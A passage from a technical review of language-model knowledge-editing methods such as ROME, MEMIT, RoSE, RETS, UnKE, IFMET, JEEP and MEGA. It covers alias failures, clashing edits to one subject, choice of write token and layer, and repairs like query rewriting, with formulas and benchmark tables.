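The second edit fixes the alias and barely affects Slovakia. But it doesn't correct the existing error for Slovakia, and it helps a third name, such as "Slovenija", only if that name's key overlaps with one of the two edited keys.

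The quality of the list therefore matters. Names can come from Wikidata or from encyclopedia redirects, which are alternative titles that lead to an article. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) used redirects to build a test called RedirectQA, which includes abbreviations, misspellings and wrong capitalization. Even unedited models often answered a question correctly under one name and incorrectly under another. Abbreviations such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially difficult, so they are worth including unless they are ambiguous.

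A language model can also generate extra edit sentences, but the instructions must specify which part to rename. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) includes a prompt for translating a sentence's "central term" into English. In its example about a Chinese company, the output has "total assets" in English and the company's name still in Chinese, so it adds a new wording for the relation but no new name for the subject.

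The closest test of the harm from separate edits comes from editing in two languages. In *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024), a multilingual version of MEMIT scored 68.2 in English and 62.8 in Chinese when it made edits only in the language being tested. When it made edits in both languages, the scores fell to 58.6 and 57.2. The paper attributes the loss to conflicts between the edits. Edits for aliases within one language might conflict less, because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

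Some editors may not need this repair for common aliases. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces another editing method, tested 100 single edits of well-known subjects from RippleEdits. Both SUIT and AlphaEdit scored 100% on aliases, while MEMIT scored 13.1%. The MEMIT figure is hard to trust, since Cohen and colleagues measured at least 86.8% on the same benchmark. MEMIT also scored only 7.4% on preserving other facts, where the other two scored 100%, so something may have gone wrong with that run. It still makes sense to test aliases before adding edits for them.

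### Why several edits to one name clash

Separate edits work for different names because the names have different keys, but several edits to the same name share one key. Suppose someone also wants to change Slovenia's capital and currency. Each of the three edits needs a different value for the key at the end of "Slovenia", but a matrix can return only one value for a given key.

MEMIT's formula shows what happens. Let n edits share the key k, let r₁ to rₙ be the changes they want in its value, and let q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. The change that MEMIT actually makes at that key is

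Δk = (r₁ + … + rₙ) × q / (1 + nq)

When nq is large, this is close to the average of the changes. If the changes are all at right angles to one another, each fact gets about 1/n of its own correction. In the Slovenia example, "Antarctica" needs a share of at least 0.375. The edit would still work after one other edit to the same name, which leaves it a share of 0.5, but not after two, which leave it 0.33.

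*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) tested this with 100 facts about people. One dataset assigned every fact to "John Smith", and the other assigned each fact to a different person. Nothing came before the name in sentences such as "John Smith's doctoral advisor is Dennis W. Sciama", so the edits to John Smith all had the same key. MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with only two edits to John Smith and was below 50% at ten, but it hardly changed when the names were different.

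Putting the relation first separates the keys somewhat. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the average distance between John Smith's keys rose from 0 to 10.5 when the sentences began with the relation, as in "The name of the doctoral advisor of". The distance between different people's keys in such sentences was 26.2, so the relation's words moved the key about 40% as far as changing the person did. This suggests that a relation-first prompt can weaken the match with an edited key, although ordinary distance doesn't measure how much of the match is lost. Edits clashed less when the keys were further apart.

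Shared words before the name can also make different subjects' keys more similar. *EAMET* (2025) found that other methods did poorly on facts about twin cities, and attributes this to the prompts all beginning with "The twin city of". EAMET tries to avoid this problem by making the wanted changes for any two facts about as similar as their keys are.

Making the edits one at a time doesn't avoid the clash. A second ROME edit sets a new value for the same key, without requiring that value to preserve the first new fact. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* found that the first edit in a sequence scored much lower when the last edit concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one. CounterFact, the usual benchmark, rarely reveals this problem because it averages only 1.1 records per subject.

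### Fitting one value to several prompts

MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by searching for one value that works for all the facts about a subject:

v = argminᵥ Σⱼ −log Pᵥ(oⱼ | s, rⱼ)

Here s is the subject, rⱼ and oⱼ are the relation and new object of the j-th fact, and Pᵥ is the model's probability when the MLP returns v at the name. The method then writes this single value with MEMIT's usual update. According to the abstract of the published version of *MEMIT-Merge*, five edits to one subject succeed 98% of the time, compared with 46% for ordinary MEMIT. The advantage shrinks with 100 edits, as these success rates show:

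| Model | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject | MEMIT, different subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 27 | 51 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 30 | 55 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31 | 67 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38 | 71 | 99 |

One vector can hold several facts about a subject, but apparently not 100. A few attributes of one country should be much easier.

The same approach might help when an edit fails on a relation-first prompt that uses the same name. Adding that prompt to the search would be safer than making a second edit at nearly the same key. The two prompts should conflict less than those in the John Smith test, because both need the same new object. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on changes in word order.

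There is some evidence that an edit can be extended to more contexts. ROME uses random text to compute its key and value, and Ma and colleagues added dialogues, unrelated text and passages about the subject, each cut to 100 tokens. This raised the success rate on questions that followed a Wikipedia passage from 55.6% to 71.8% when the question named the subject, but only from 21.0% to 29.0% when it used a pronoun.

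*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* also uses more varied text, and penalizes differences in hidden states between contexts so that the value doesn't fit a few contexts too closely. These changes make the edit more reliable across contexts that use the original name, but they don't provide a key for a new name.

Fitting several facts at once can make the edit fragile. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues asked about edited facts in the form of instructions, and MEMIT-Merge gave the new answer 75.5% of the time. Their own method, RoSE, reached 86.7%. RoSE fits the value to statements, questions and instructions, and replaces the matrix C in the update with the identity matrix. In the Slovenia example, replacing C changes the share to

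s(k) = (2k₁ + k₂) / 5

"Republic of Slovenia" would then receive 0.70 of the correction instead of 0.25, which is enough for the edit to work. But Slovakia would still receive 0.68, and a key of (2, 0), which points in the most common direction, would receive 0.80 instead of 0.50.

Liu and colleagues argue that real models don't need C to protect unrelated facts, because the keys of different subjects are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.04. In their test, RoSE did little damage to unrelated facts, scoring 63.3 against 63.8 for MEMIT-Merge. But some keys can be close together even when the average cosine is low, and Yan and colleagues found such keys for subjects like Michael Jordan. RoSE also requires all the facts about a subject to go into one batch, so it doesn't suit facts that arrive over time.

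### Moving other names' keys towards the edited key

A list of names is never complete. Yan and colleagues therefore trained an adapter, a small network inserted just before the edited matrix, to change the keys themselves. They call it the Robust Edit Pathway. It has two parts, a gate that decides whether to change a token's key and a projection that determines the change:

k̂ = k + g(k) × p(k)

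Here k is the original key, g(k) is a single number from the gate, p(k) is a vector from the projection, and k̂ is the adjusted key. When the model answers prompts, the adapter adjusts a key only if g(k) exceeds a threshold of 0.9.

To train the adapter, they collect keys at the last token of rephrased names in various contexts. They then minimize

L = −|(k̂ₛ / ‖k̂ₛ‖)ᵀC⁻¹k*| + α × MSE(k̂*, k*)

- k̂ₛ is the adjusted key of another name for the subject. The first term rewards a close match with the edited key k*.
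- Dividing by the length ‖k̂ₛ‖ prevents the adapter from lowering the loss just by making keys longer, which it did in early attempts.
- k̂* is what the adapter turns the edited key into. The mean squared error (MSE) penalizes any change, so that the original name still works.
- α sets the weight of this penalty. The main text gives it as 50,000 and the appendix as 100,000.

Training takes only ten steps per adapter and never uses the new object. Moving the key for "Republic of Slovenia" halfway to the edited key would give (2, 0.25). Its share would rise from 0.25 to 0.625, and "Antarctica" would lead by 2 logits instead of trailing by 1.

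Yan and colleagues trained on half of the rephrased names for each subject and kept the other half for testing. These are the results for single ROME edits to Llama-2-7B on CounterFact:

| Test | ROME | With the adapter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Rephrased subject, seen in training | 61.0 | 88.0 | +27.0 |
| Rephrased subject, unseen | 62.6 | 75.5 | +12.9 |
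| Shuffled subject tokens, seen in training | 13.0 | 59.9 | +46.9 |
| Shuffled subject tokens, unseen | 13.7 | 28.7 | +15.0 |
| After long context, unseen | 89.8 | 91.3 | +1.5 |
| Locality (related facts left intact) | 96.1 | 94.6 | −1.5 |

The adapter repaired about 70% of the failures on names it was trained on but only about a third of those on new names. For a name already on the list, a separate edit is probably better, because ROME nearly always succeeds on its own edit prompt, while the adapter still failed on 12% of its training names. The adapter's main advantage is its 12.9-point gain on new names.

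The side effects depend on the model:

| Model and method | Unseen rephrased subject | Unseen shuffled tokens | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 73.4 → 84.4 | 32.0 → 45.2 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 71.8 → 84.8 | 14.3 → 41.6 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, ROME | 62.7 → 75.6 | 18.1 → 65.4 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, MEMIT | 74.8 → 89.7 | 29.7 → 72.3 | 90.3 → 81.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, EMMET | 70.5 → 89.2 | 30.0 → 87.1 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

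On Qwen2-7B, the large gains on shuffled tokens look worrying, because an adapter that maps most scrambled names to the edited key may also be changing too many other keys. The locality scores support this reading, since the largest gain on shuffled tokens came with the largest loss in locality, 16.1 points.

The loss function may be partly responsible. It has no term for unrelated subjects, so only the gate's threshold and the penalty for changing the edited key limit the adapter. Raising either improved locality but eventually made the edit less robust. The loss function's first term also uses an absolute value, so it rewards a strongly negative match as much as a strongly positive one. But a negative share pushes the output away from the new answer.

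A more recent method, *ALOE* (2026), trains its keys on paraphrases that should trigger the edit, unrelated inputs that should not, and prompts about the same subject with a different relation. ALOE can't simply replace the adapter, because its keys cover the whole request instead of just the subject. But the same kinds of examples could be added to the adapter's training.

Because the adapter's gate depends on the key, one can't fold the adapter into the edited matrix, so running the model requires extra code. Yan and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and it isn't clear how adapters for hundreds of subjects would interact.

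An adapter can't repair most failures with pronouns or implied subjects, because its only input is the key at the current token, which may not yet identify the subject.

### Rewriting the prompt to name the subject

A rewriting step can turn the prompt "Slovenia joined the European Union in 2004. It belongs to the continent of" into "Slovenia belongs to the continent of". This replaces "It" with the edited name, so the edit can take effect. The step requires no change to the weights, and it could also replace "Republic of Slovenia" with "Slovenia".

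Ma and colleagues tried this with ROME on 1,000 CounterFact records. Before answering, a model received the prompt along with worked examples of how to extract the underlying question. The edited model then received both the original prompt and the extracted question. In one version, the edited Llama-2-7B did the extraction itself, and in another an outside model, GLM-4, did it. In a narrower version, the edited model rewrote the question only if a pronoun replaced the subject. The table shows success rates:

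| Prompt | ROME alone | Edited model rewrites pronouns | Edited model extracts the question | GLM-4 extracts the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun after Wikipedia text | 21.0 | 36.8 | 45.2 | 67.0 |
| Name after Wikipedia text | 55.6 | 62.6 | 62.1 | 74.0 |
| Fill in the blank | 67.0 | 66.7 | 41.7 | 70.4 |
| User doubts the answer | 16.9 | 16.9 | 75.5 | 51.3 |

With GLM-4, the gap between naming the subject and using a pronoun shrank from 34.6 to 7.0 points, so most of the remaining failures probably have little to do with the pronoun. The Wikipedia passage was still in the prompt, and its clues to the old answer could have influenced the model. Sending only the extracted question might work better when the rest of the text isn't needed, but Ma and colleagues didn't test that.

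Some of the gain may also come from repeating the question. The narrower version raised success by 7 points even on prompts that already named the subject, where there should have been no pronoun to replace. A control that repeats the original question without naming the subject would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

Success depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. When the edited model did the extraction, success on fill-in-the-blank questions fell from 67.0% to 41.7%, while using GLM-4 raised it slightly. All three worked examples in the extraction prompt had the same answer, "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is", and a small model may have copied it or otherwise extracted the wrong question. Rewriting only when necessary avoids this damage, but it requires detecting the pronoun correctly.

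The test also favored rewriting because its questions kept the wording of the edit prompt, so replacing "it" with the name often restored that prompt exactly. If a question were freely worded, the rewritten version might name the subject but still phrase the relation in a way for which the edit works less well.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on whether someone can list the name, whether its key identifies the subject, and whether the edit works once the name is present:

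| Failure | What to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A known alias, abbreviation or spelling | A separate edit for that name | Names outside the list may still fail |
| An ambiguous abbreviation | Rewriting it as the full name | The rewriter needs enough context |
| Many unpredictable variants of a name | The adapter, after checking locality | It misses many new names and may affect other subjects |
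| A pronoun whose subject appears earlier | Rewriting with a capable model | An extra model call for each question |
| A description that only implies the subject | Rewriting it as the name | The rewriter has to identify the subject, and Ma and colleagues didn't test this |
| The edited name in a new context or word order | One value fitted to more prompts | The gain for word order is unknown |

For the Slovenia edit, adding "Republic of Slovenia" as a separate edit and rewriting "it" as "Slovenia" would make sense. If users ask about "the country whose capital is Ljubljana", an outside model could replace that description with "Slovenia" too. None of these steps corrects the error for Slovakia, which requires a more specific edit.

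A system that identifies the subject of each question in order to rewrite it could instead look up the new fact and put it in the prompt, leaving the weights unedited. IKE, which works this way, scored 83.5% on the pronoun questions without any rewriting, compared with 67.0% for ROME with GLM-4. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that retrieval-based methods stayed robust through both single edits and long sequences of edits. A weight edit with a rewriter makes more sense when the edited model also has to work without the lookup, for instance when other people will download and run it.

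## Writing the edit at another token or layer

The repairs so far all write at the last subject token. Other methods write later in the prompt, in higher layers, or in two places at once. A key formed late in the prompt can include the relation, and sometimes a subject that the prompt only implies, but it also changes more when someone rewords the question. These methods are most worth using when the usual edit fails in a particular way, such as by damaging the subject's other facts.

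### What a later key represents

The key at "le" is the same whether a sentence about the Space Needle goes on to give its location or its height. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the key at "of" reflects the whole sentence, so an edit written there could change the location without changing the height.

But "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" ends in the same words. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared keys from the ends of prompts. The average cosine similarity was 0.54 among prompts with the same relation but different subjects, and 0.39 among paraphrases. Changing the subject therefore changed the key less than rewording the prompt did, while an edit that should follow the subject needs the opposite. These are ordinary cosines, and the whitened similarities could differ.

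### Editing at the end of the relation

The same paper introduced RETS, which writes the edit at the last token of the relation to protect the subject's other facts. When ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the edit also changed his club from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua.

Liu and colleagues chose the position by running causal tracing with the noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring an MLP or attention output at the last relation token recovered 2.23 percentage points on average, and no other position recovered more than 0.06. However, the last relation token was also the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so a strong effect there is unsurprising. Relation words before the subject had almost no effect.

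The RETS paper chose the layer by checking which words the hidden state at that token made most likely. The share of these words that fit the relation, such as names of languages, rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then leveled off. RETS therefore edits layer 36 in GPT-2 XL, layer 18 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 23 of 32 in Llama-2-7B.

The procedure follows ROME, with one addition. The edited key k* is the average key at the end of the full edit prompt, with various texts in front. To protect other subjects, RETS also collects keys from the ends of 20,000 CounterFact prompts and asks the new matrix to preserve their values:

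W' = W + Λ((C + KᵣKᵣᵀ)⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The columns of Kᵣ are the collected keys, and Λ is again set so that W'k* equals the new value. A token's share of the correction is the whitened similarity with C + KᵣKᵣᵀ in place of C.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the addition does. The first number in a key stands for the relation and the second for the subject. C starts as diag(1, 1), and the collected prompts change it to diag(10, 1) because the first number is large in all of their keys.

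| Source of the key | Key | Share with C alone | Share with the collected keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Another subject, same relation | (2, 0) | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Same subject, another relation | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The collected keys protect other subjects by reducing the weight of the relation. But the key then behaves more like a subject key, and the subject's other facts lose some of their protection. The results on GPT-2 XL have the same pattern:

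| Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Other subjects | Subject's other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without the collected keys | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

The last column comes from a test that Liu and colleagues added to CounterFact. They wrote prompts about other relations of the edited subject and counted a success if the model's original answer stayed more probable than the new object. RETS nearly doubled ROME's score on this test but lost 25 points on paraphrases. It also lost 25 points on paraphrases with GPT-J and 19 with Llama-2-7B.

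The protection for other subjects may also look better than it is, because the collected prompts come from the same dataset as the test. It also lowers the quality of the text that the edited model writes. With GPT-2 XL, the fluency score was 622.6 for ROME and 577.4 for RETS, but 626.1 for RETS without the collected keys. RETS has only been shown to work for one fact at a time.

### Keeping the subject's key but changing the value

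In *Causal Path Alignment*, a later paper from the same group, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) return to the last subject token and argue that ROME's search for v* takes a shortcut. The gradients are initially large at both the last subject token and the last relation token, so the search could use either. But after 100 edits to GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B, the MLP outputs at the subject had gained far more influence on the answer than those at the relation. v* had come to favor the new object regardless of which relation was in the prompt.

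Their method, CPA, splits the search in two:

1. It finds a hidden state hᵣ* at the last relation token, in a layer above the edited one, that makes the model give the new object. A penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to what they were.
2. It finds a value v at the last subject token that makes the model produce hᵣ* at the relation, by minimizing ‖hᵣ(v) − hᵣ*‖.

An ordinary weight update then ties v to the subject's key. Liu and colleagues report that this approach consistently protects the subject's other facts better, with few side effects, and they criticize RETS for reducing fluency.

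The second step doesn't fully block the shortcut, because layers above the one with hᵣ* can still read the value directly from the name. CPA changes what the edit does once it triggers but leaves the key as it was, so an alias that doesn't match the key in a ROME edit won't match it here either.

### Statements in which every word matters

Some edits target a whole statement rather than a single subject. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, edited judgments about whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. Editing that judgment at "Soil" would also tend to change the judgment on "Soil absorbs fire", which should stay the same. The key at the verb can also include the subject, and the key at the object can include the whole statement.

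"Editing Common Sense in Transformers" first trained GPT-2 Large and XL to answer "True" or "False", because the original models did poorly and causal tracing found no pattern in them. After training, tracing found clear effects at the subject, the verb and the object. The paper then tried MEMIT at the last token of each of these parts, tuning the write position along with the group of layers and the learning rate.

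On GPT-2 XL, the tuned version improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 4.58% on one dataset and 1.99% on another. These gains combine the effects of the token and the layers, and they were measured on the data used for tuning. On new statements, the tuned edits beat further fine-tuning by about 11% on both datasets.

The tests included sentences such as "Dirt absorbs oil", which use synonyms that resemble aliases. But the score combines results for subject, verb and object synonyms, so it can't show which write position works best when the subject is given a new name.

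### UnKE and whole passages of text

UnKE, a method by Deng and colleagues, stores a long answer to a question, such as what Charles Strachey achieved in British law and politics. It writes the edit at the last token of the question, in layer 7 of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

What they call a key is the hidden state that layer 7 passes on at that token, which can reflect the entire question. UnKE searches for a target state z that makes the model write the desired answer, then retrains all of layer 7, attention included, to produce z. The training minimizes three sums of squared errors:

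L = ‖f(q) − z‖² + Σᵢ ‖f(qᵢ) − hᵢ‖² + Σₜ ‖f(t) − hₜ‖²

Here f is the output of the retrained layer, q is the last token of the question, the qᵢ are the question's earlier tokens, and t runs over tokens of unrelated text. hᵢ and hₜ are the states before the edit. The second term matters most in practice. Without it, the similarity in meaning between the model's answer and the target fell from 99.6 to 21.2, probably because retraining layer 7 also changed the states of the earlier tokens, while the search had found a z that worked with the original states.

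UnKE reproduced the target text almost word for word on the original questions, with an overlap score of 98.7, compared with 45.1 for ROME. On paraphrased questions, UnKE scored 77.7 and ROME scored 39.1. UnKE also beat ROME on the short facts of KEBench, scoring 94.3% on original questions and 86.4% on paraphrases. However, it preserved other facts about the subject less well than ROME did, scoring 90.4% compared with 96.8%.

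Reproducing a text is easier than using it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, asked edited models about individual facts in the same kind of text. The table gives the word overlap between their answers and the correct ones:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.5 | 13.4 |
| UnKE | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| AlphaEdit, after splitting the text into facts | 31.6 | 24.5 |
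| Fine-tuning on the text | 36.0 | 31.0 |
| COIN | 44.5 | 35.3 |

UnKE did about as well as the unedited model. AlphaEdit, which writes each fact at the last token of its subject, did much better, even though splitting a text into facts loses information. Zhou and colleagues suspect that UnKE ties the text to the one question used for the edit. Deng and colleagues had reported a better result for UnKE on such questions, with a factual score of 42.5 against 24.4 for ROME, but they used older models and gave no score for the unedited models.

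Fine-tuning on a passage causes a milder form of the same problem. Facts near the end of the passage were harder to recall than facts near the start, and adding the earlier text before the question restored most of the lost probability. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified proof of how this can happen, in which the model's prediction depends on one relevant token and one background token. A training step links the answer more strongly to the two tokens together, so the model can return to its old answer when the background token is missing.

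Their remedy, COIN, trains the model to make similar predictions from the full passage and from only its last few tokens. Training on separate sentences worked less well, which they attribute partly to pronouns. A sentence that begins with "He" teaches the model little about a person named in the previous sentence.

### Adding an edit in deeper layers

Zhang and colleagues add a deeper edit to handle prompts that only imply the subject. Their method, IFMET, first makes an ordinary edit in the early layers from a direct prompt, such as "The capital city of Spain is". It then computes a second edit from a prompt that implies Spain without naming it, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", and writes it into deeper layers. This second edit targets the lookup they had found at the end of the prompt, where the key can reflect both the relation and the country inferred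 from the prompt.

As expected, the second edit helped a lot when the edited fact came last in a chain of questions, where the prompt usually only implied the fact's subject. GPT-J then gave the new answer 33.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% after the early edit alone, and the old answer 24.3% of the time, down from 41.9%. When the edited fact came in the middle of the chain, the second edit didn't help. GPT-J gave the new answer 15.3% of the time with it and 16.1% without it.

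They also took the method apart on a smaller set of questions. In this table, the early edit uses PMET with the direct prompt:

| Edits made | Multi-step questions | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Early edit only | 15.9 | 88.2 |
| Early edit, then deep edit from an indirect prompt | 28.4 | 99.6 |
| Early edit, then deep edit from the direct prompt | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Early edit, then early edit from an indirect prompt | 15.1 | 99.6 |
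| Deep edit from an indirect prompt only | 23.1 | 66.6 |

Using only the deeper layers or only the indirect prompt had little effect. This fits the idea that the edit needs a key formed after the model has identified the subject. It also means that moving an existing edit to a deeper layer isn't enough to solve the problem.

The main weakness is that each indirect prompt describes the subject in only one way. Spain can also be described as the country of Pablo Picasso or of the Prado, and a key from the Barcelona prompt may match those descriptions poorly. Zhang and colleagues built their indirect prompts from facts in the test benchmark, so some test questions may use the same description as the edit. A fairer test would set aside some descriptions that no edit prompt uses.

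### Editing low and high layers together

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, also edit two groups of layers, but from a single direct prompt. Their method, JEEP, edits low layers at the last subject token and high layers at the prediction position. They chose these places by comparing how the old and new objects rank in the hidden states of an unedited model. The old object rose in rank relative to the new one at the subject in the low layers, and again at the end of the prompt in the first of the high layers.

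JEEP searches for both changes at once, so that neither has to do the whole job:

minimize −log P(new object | δ₁, δ₂) + β₁‖δ₁‖ + β₂‖δ₂‖ + α × KL

The vector δ₁ is the change to the hidden state at the subject, and δ₂ is the change at the prediction position. The β terms keep the changes small, and the last term limits the effect on what the model predicts directly after the name. JEEP also caps the length of each change relative to the state it alters, with a tighter cap in the high layers because changes there affect the output more. It then uses MEMIT's update to edit the low layers first and the high layers second.

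Shi and colleagues tested each part by writing 10,000 CounterFact facts into LLaMA 7B:

| Where the edit is written | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low layers, last subject token | 98.4 | 80.6 | 76.3 |
| High layers, prediction position | 89.8 | 56.6 | 60.7 |
| Both, with separate searches | 98.2 | 83.3 | 72.5 |
| Both, with a joint search | 99.8 | 85.4 | 75.7 |

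The first two rows are the most direct comparison of early and late write positions in a large batch of edits, although both the layers and the tokens differ. The late edit was 24 points worse on paraphrases and nearly 16 points worse on other subjects. Adding it to the early edit still helped a little, provided the two searches ran together.

JEEP's benefit over simpler methods is small. PMET, which edits only low layers, scored 86.2 on paraphrases in the same test, slightly above JEEP, but 73.2 on other subjects. JEEP's late edit also comes from a prompt that names the subject, so there is no particular reason to expect it to help when the subject is only implied. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a deep edit from a direct prompt barely helped in such cases.

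### Steering hidden states instead of changing weights

MEGA, a method by Cao and colleagues, shifts the hidden states at the end of the prompt while the model runs. They chose the layers based on models that other methods had edited. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to the new object, while attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one.

For each edit, MEGA collects hidden states from many prompts that should trigger it and from prompts that lead to the new answer. It compresses them to 512 dimensions and fits a map from the first group to the second:

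m(h) = Ah + b

A detector measures how far each new prompt is from the edit's prompts. If the prompt is close enough, MEGA applies the map at layers 13 to 31 in Llama-2-7B. In GPT-2 XL, it uses layers 15 to 40 for CounterFact and 31 to 47 for RippleEdits.

On CounterFact, steering layers 0 to 25 of GPT-2 XL worked for 22% of edits, while steering layers 15 to 40 worked for 99%. Steering only the MLP outputs almost never worked. This doesn't count against editing MLP weights at the subject, because attention still has to carry the effect of such an edit to the end of the prompt.

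MEGA handles changes in wording by learning from many paraphrases. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 91% of CounterFact paraphrases, compared with 81% for ROME. It was also better at keeping the new answer when a user disputed it, scoring 100% and 97% on two such prompts, compared with 3% and 41% for ROME.

These are the scores on RippleEdits for descriptions that imply the subject and for the subject's other facts:

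| Method | GPT-2 XL, implied subject | GPT-2 XL, other facts | Llama-2-7B, implied subject | Llama-2-7B, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0 | 27 | 4 | 53 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 38 | 3 | 41 |
| SAKE | 35 | 38 | 24 | 48 |
| MEGA | 45 | 32 | 25 | 33 |

Steering late states helped with implied subjects, where ROME and MEMIT almost always failed. But MEGA's training prompts for this benchmark included ten logical implications of each edit, so the map may have learned from descriptions much like those in the test. The GPT-2 XL scores for implied subjects are also all multiples of 5%, which suggests that only about 20 questions counted toward them.

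On Llama-2-7B, MEGA damaged the subject's other facts more than ROME did. A key or state at the end of the prompt can distinguish relations, but this helps only if the method's detector and map also distinguish them. The detector also adds a new way for the edit to fail, because if a prompt lies too far from the examples, the model gives the old answer however well the map works.

### Comparing the methods on the same failure

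None of these studies reports separate scores for word order or pronouns, and few report any for aliases or implied subjects:

| Method | Aliases | Implied subjects |
|---|---|---|
| RETS | No separate score | No separate score |
| MEMIT tuned for common sense | Synonyms, mixed with other changes | No separate score |
| UnKE | No separate score | 34.0 on multi-step questions, against 29.2 with no edit |
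| IFMET | No separate score | 33.4, against 6.5 for the early edit alone |
| JEEP | No separate score | No separate score |
| MEGA | 64 on both models | 45 and 25, against 0 and 4 for ROME |

The scores in different rows come from different questions and models. The UnKE figure is from Zhou and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, and it also covers questions that name the edited subject. ROME scored 42.0 in the same tests, so writing at the end of the question gave UnKE no advantage. IFMET and MEGA improved results on implied subjects, but both used training prompts that went beyond a direct statement of the fact. Training prompts may therefore matter as much as the write position.

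I would expect a key taken from the prompt's last token to handle changes in word order worse than one taken from the subject's last token. Changing "The Space Needle is located in the city of" to "The city that is home to the Space Needle is" replaces the prompt's last token and nearly all the words before it, but "le" still ends the same name.

Results with pronouns are harder to predict. By the end of "It is located in the city of", the model may have linked "It" to the Space Needle, and a late key could include that link. The key could also match just because the question ends in the same words as the edit prompt, as may have happened with fine-tuning in Ma and colleagues' pronoun test.

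### Choosing where to write

For a fact about a named subject that people will ask about in many ways, the last subject token is still the best place to start. If the edit damages the subject's other facts, CPA is worth trying before RETS because CPA keeps the key that handles paraphrases well. RETS makes sense when there are only a few edits and protecting those other facts matters more than handling paraphrases and producing fluent text.

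If users will describe the subject without naming it, a second edit in deeper layers can help, but only if it includes an indirect prompt for each common kind of description. Rewriting the question to include the subject's name avoids having to list those descriptions. UnKE is a good choice when the model should reproduce a long answer to a known question. If people will ask about the separate facts in that answer, it is better to edit those facts one by one or to train on the text with a method like COIN.

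Steering works well when a model's operator can run extra code with it and wants to be able to remove an edit easily. The edit isn't in the weights, so steering is a poor choice for a model that others will download.

Anyone who writes the edit at a late token in the prompt should test the exact wording of the edit prompt with other subjects. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts do roughly this, but only for subjects that shared the edited subject's old answer. For the Space Needle edit, the test should also include towers outside Seattle, since the model might now complete "is located in the city of" with Paris for any of them.
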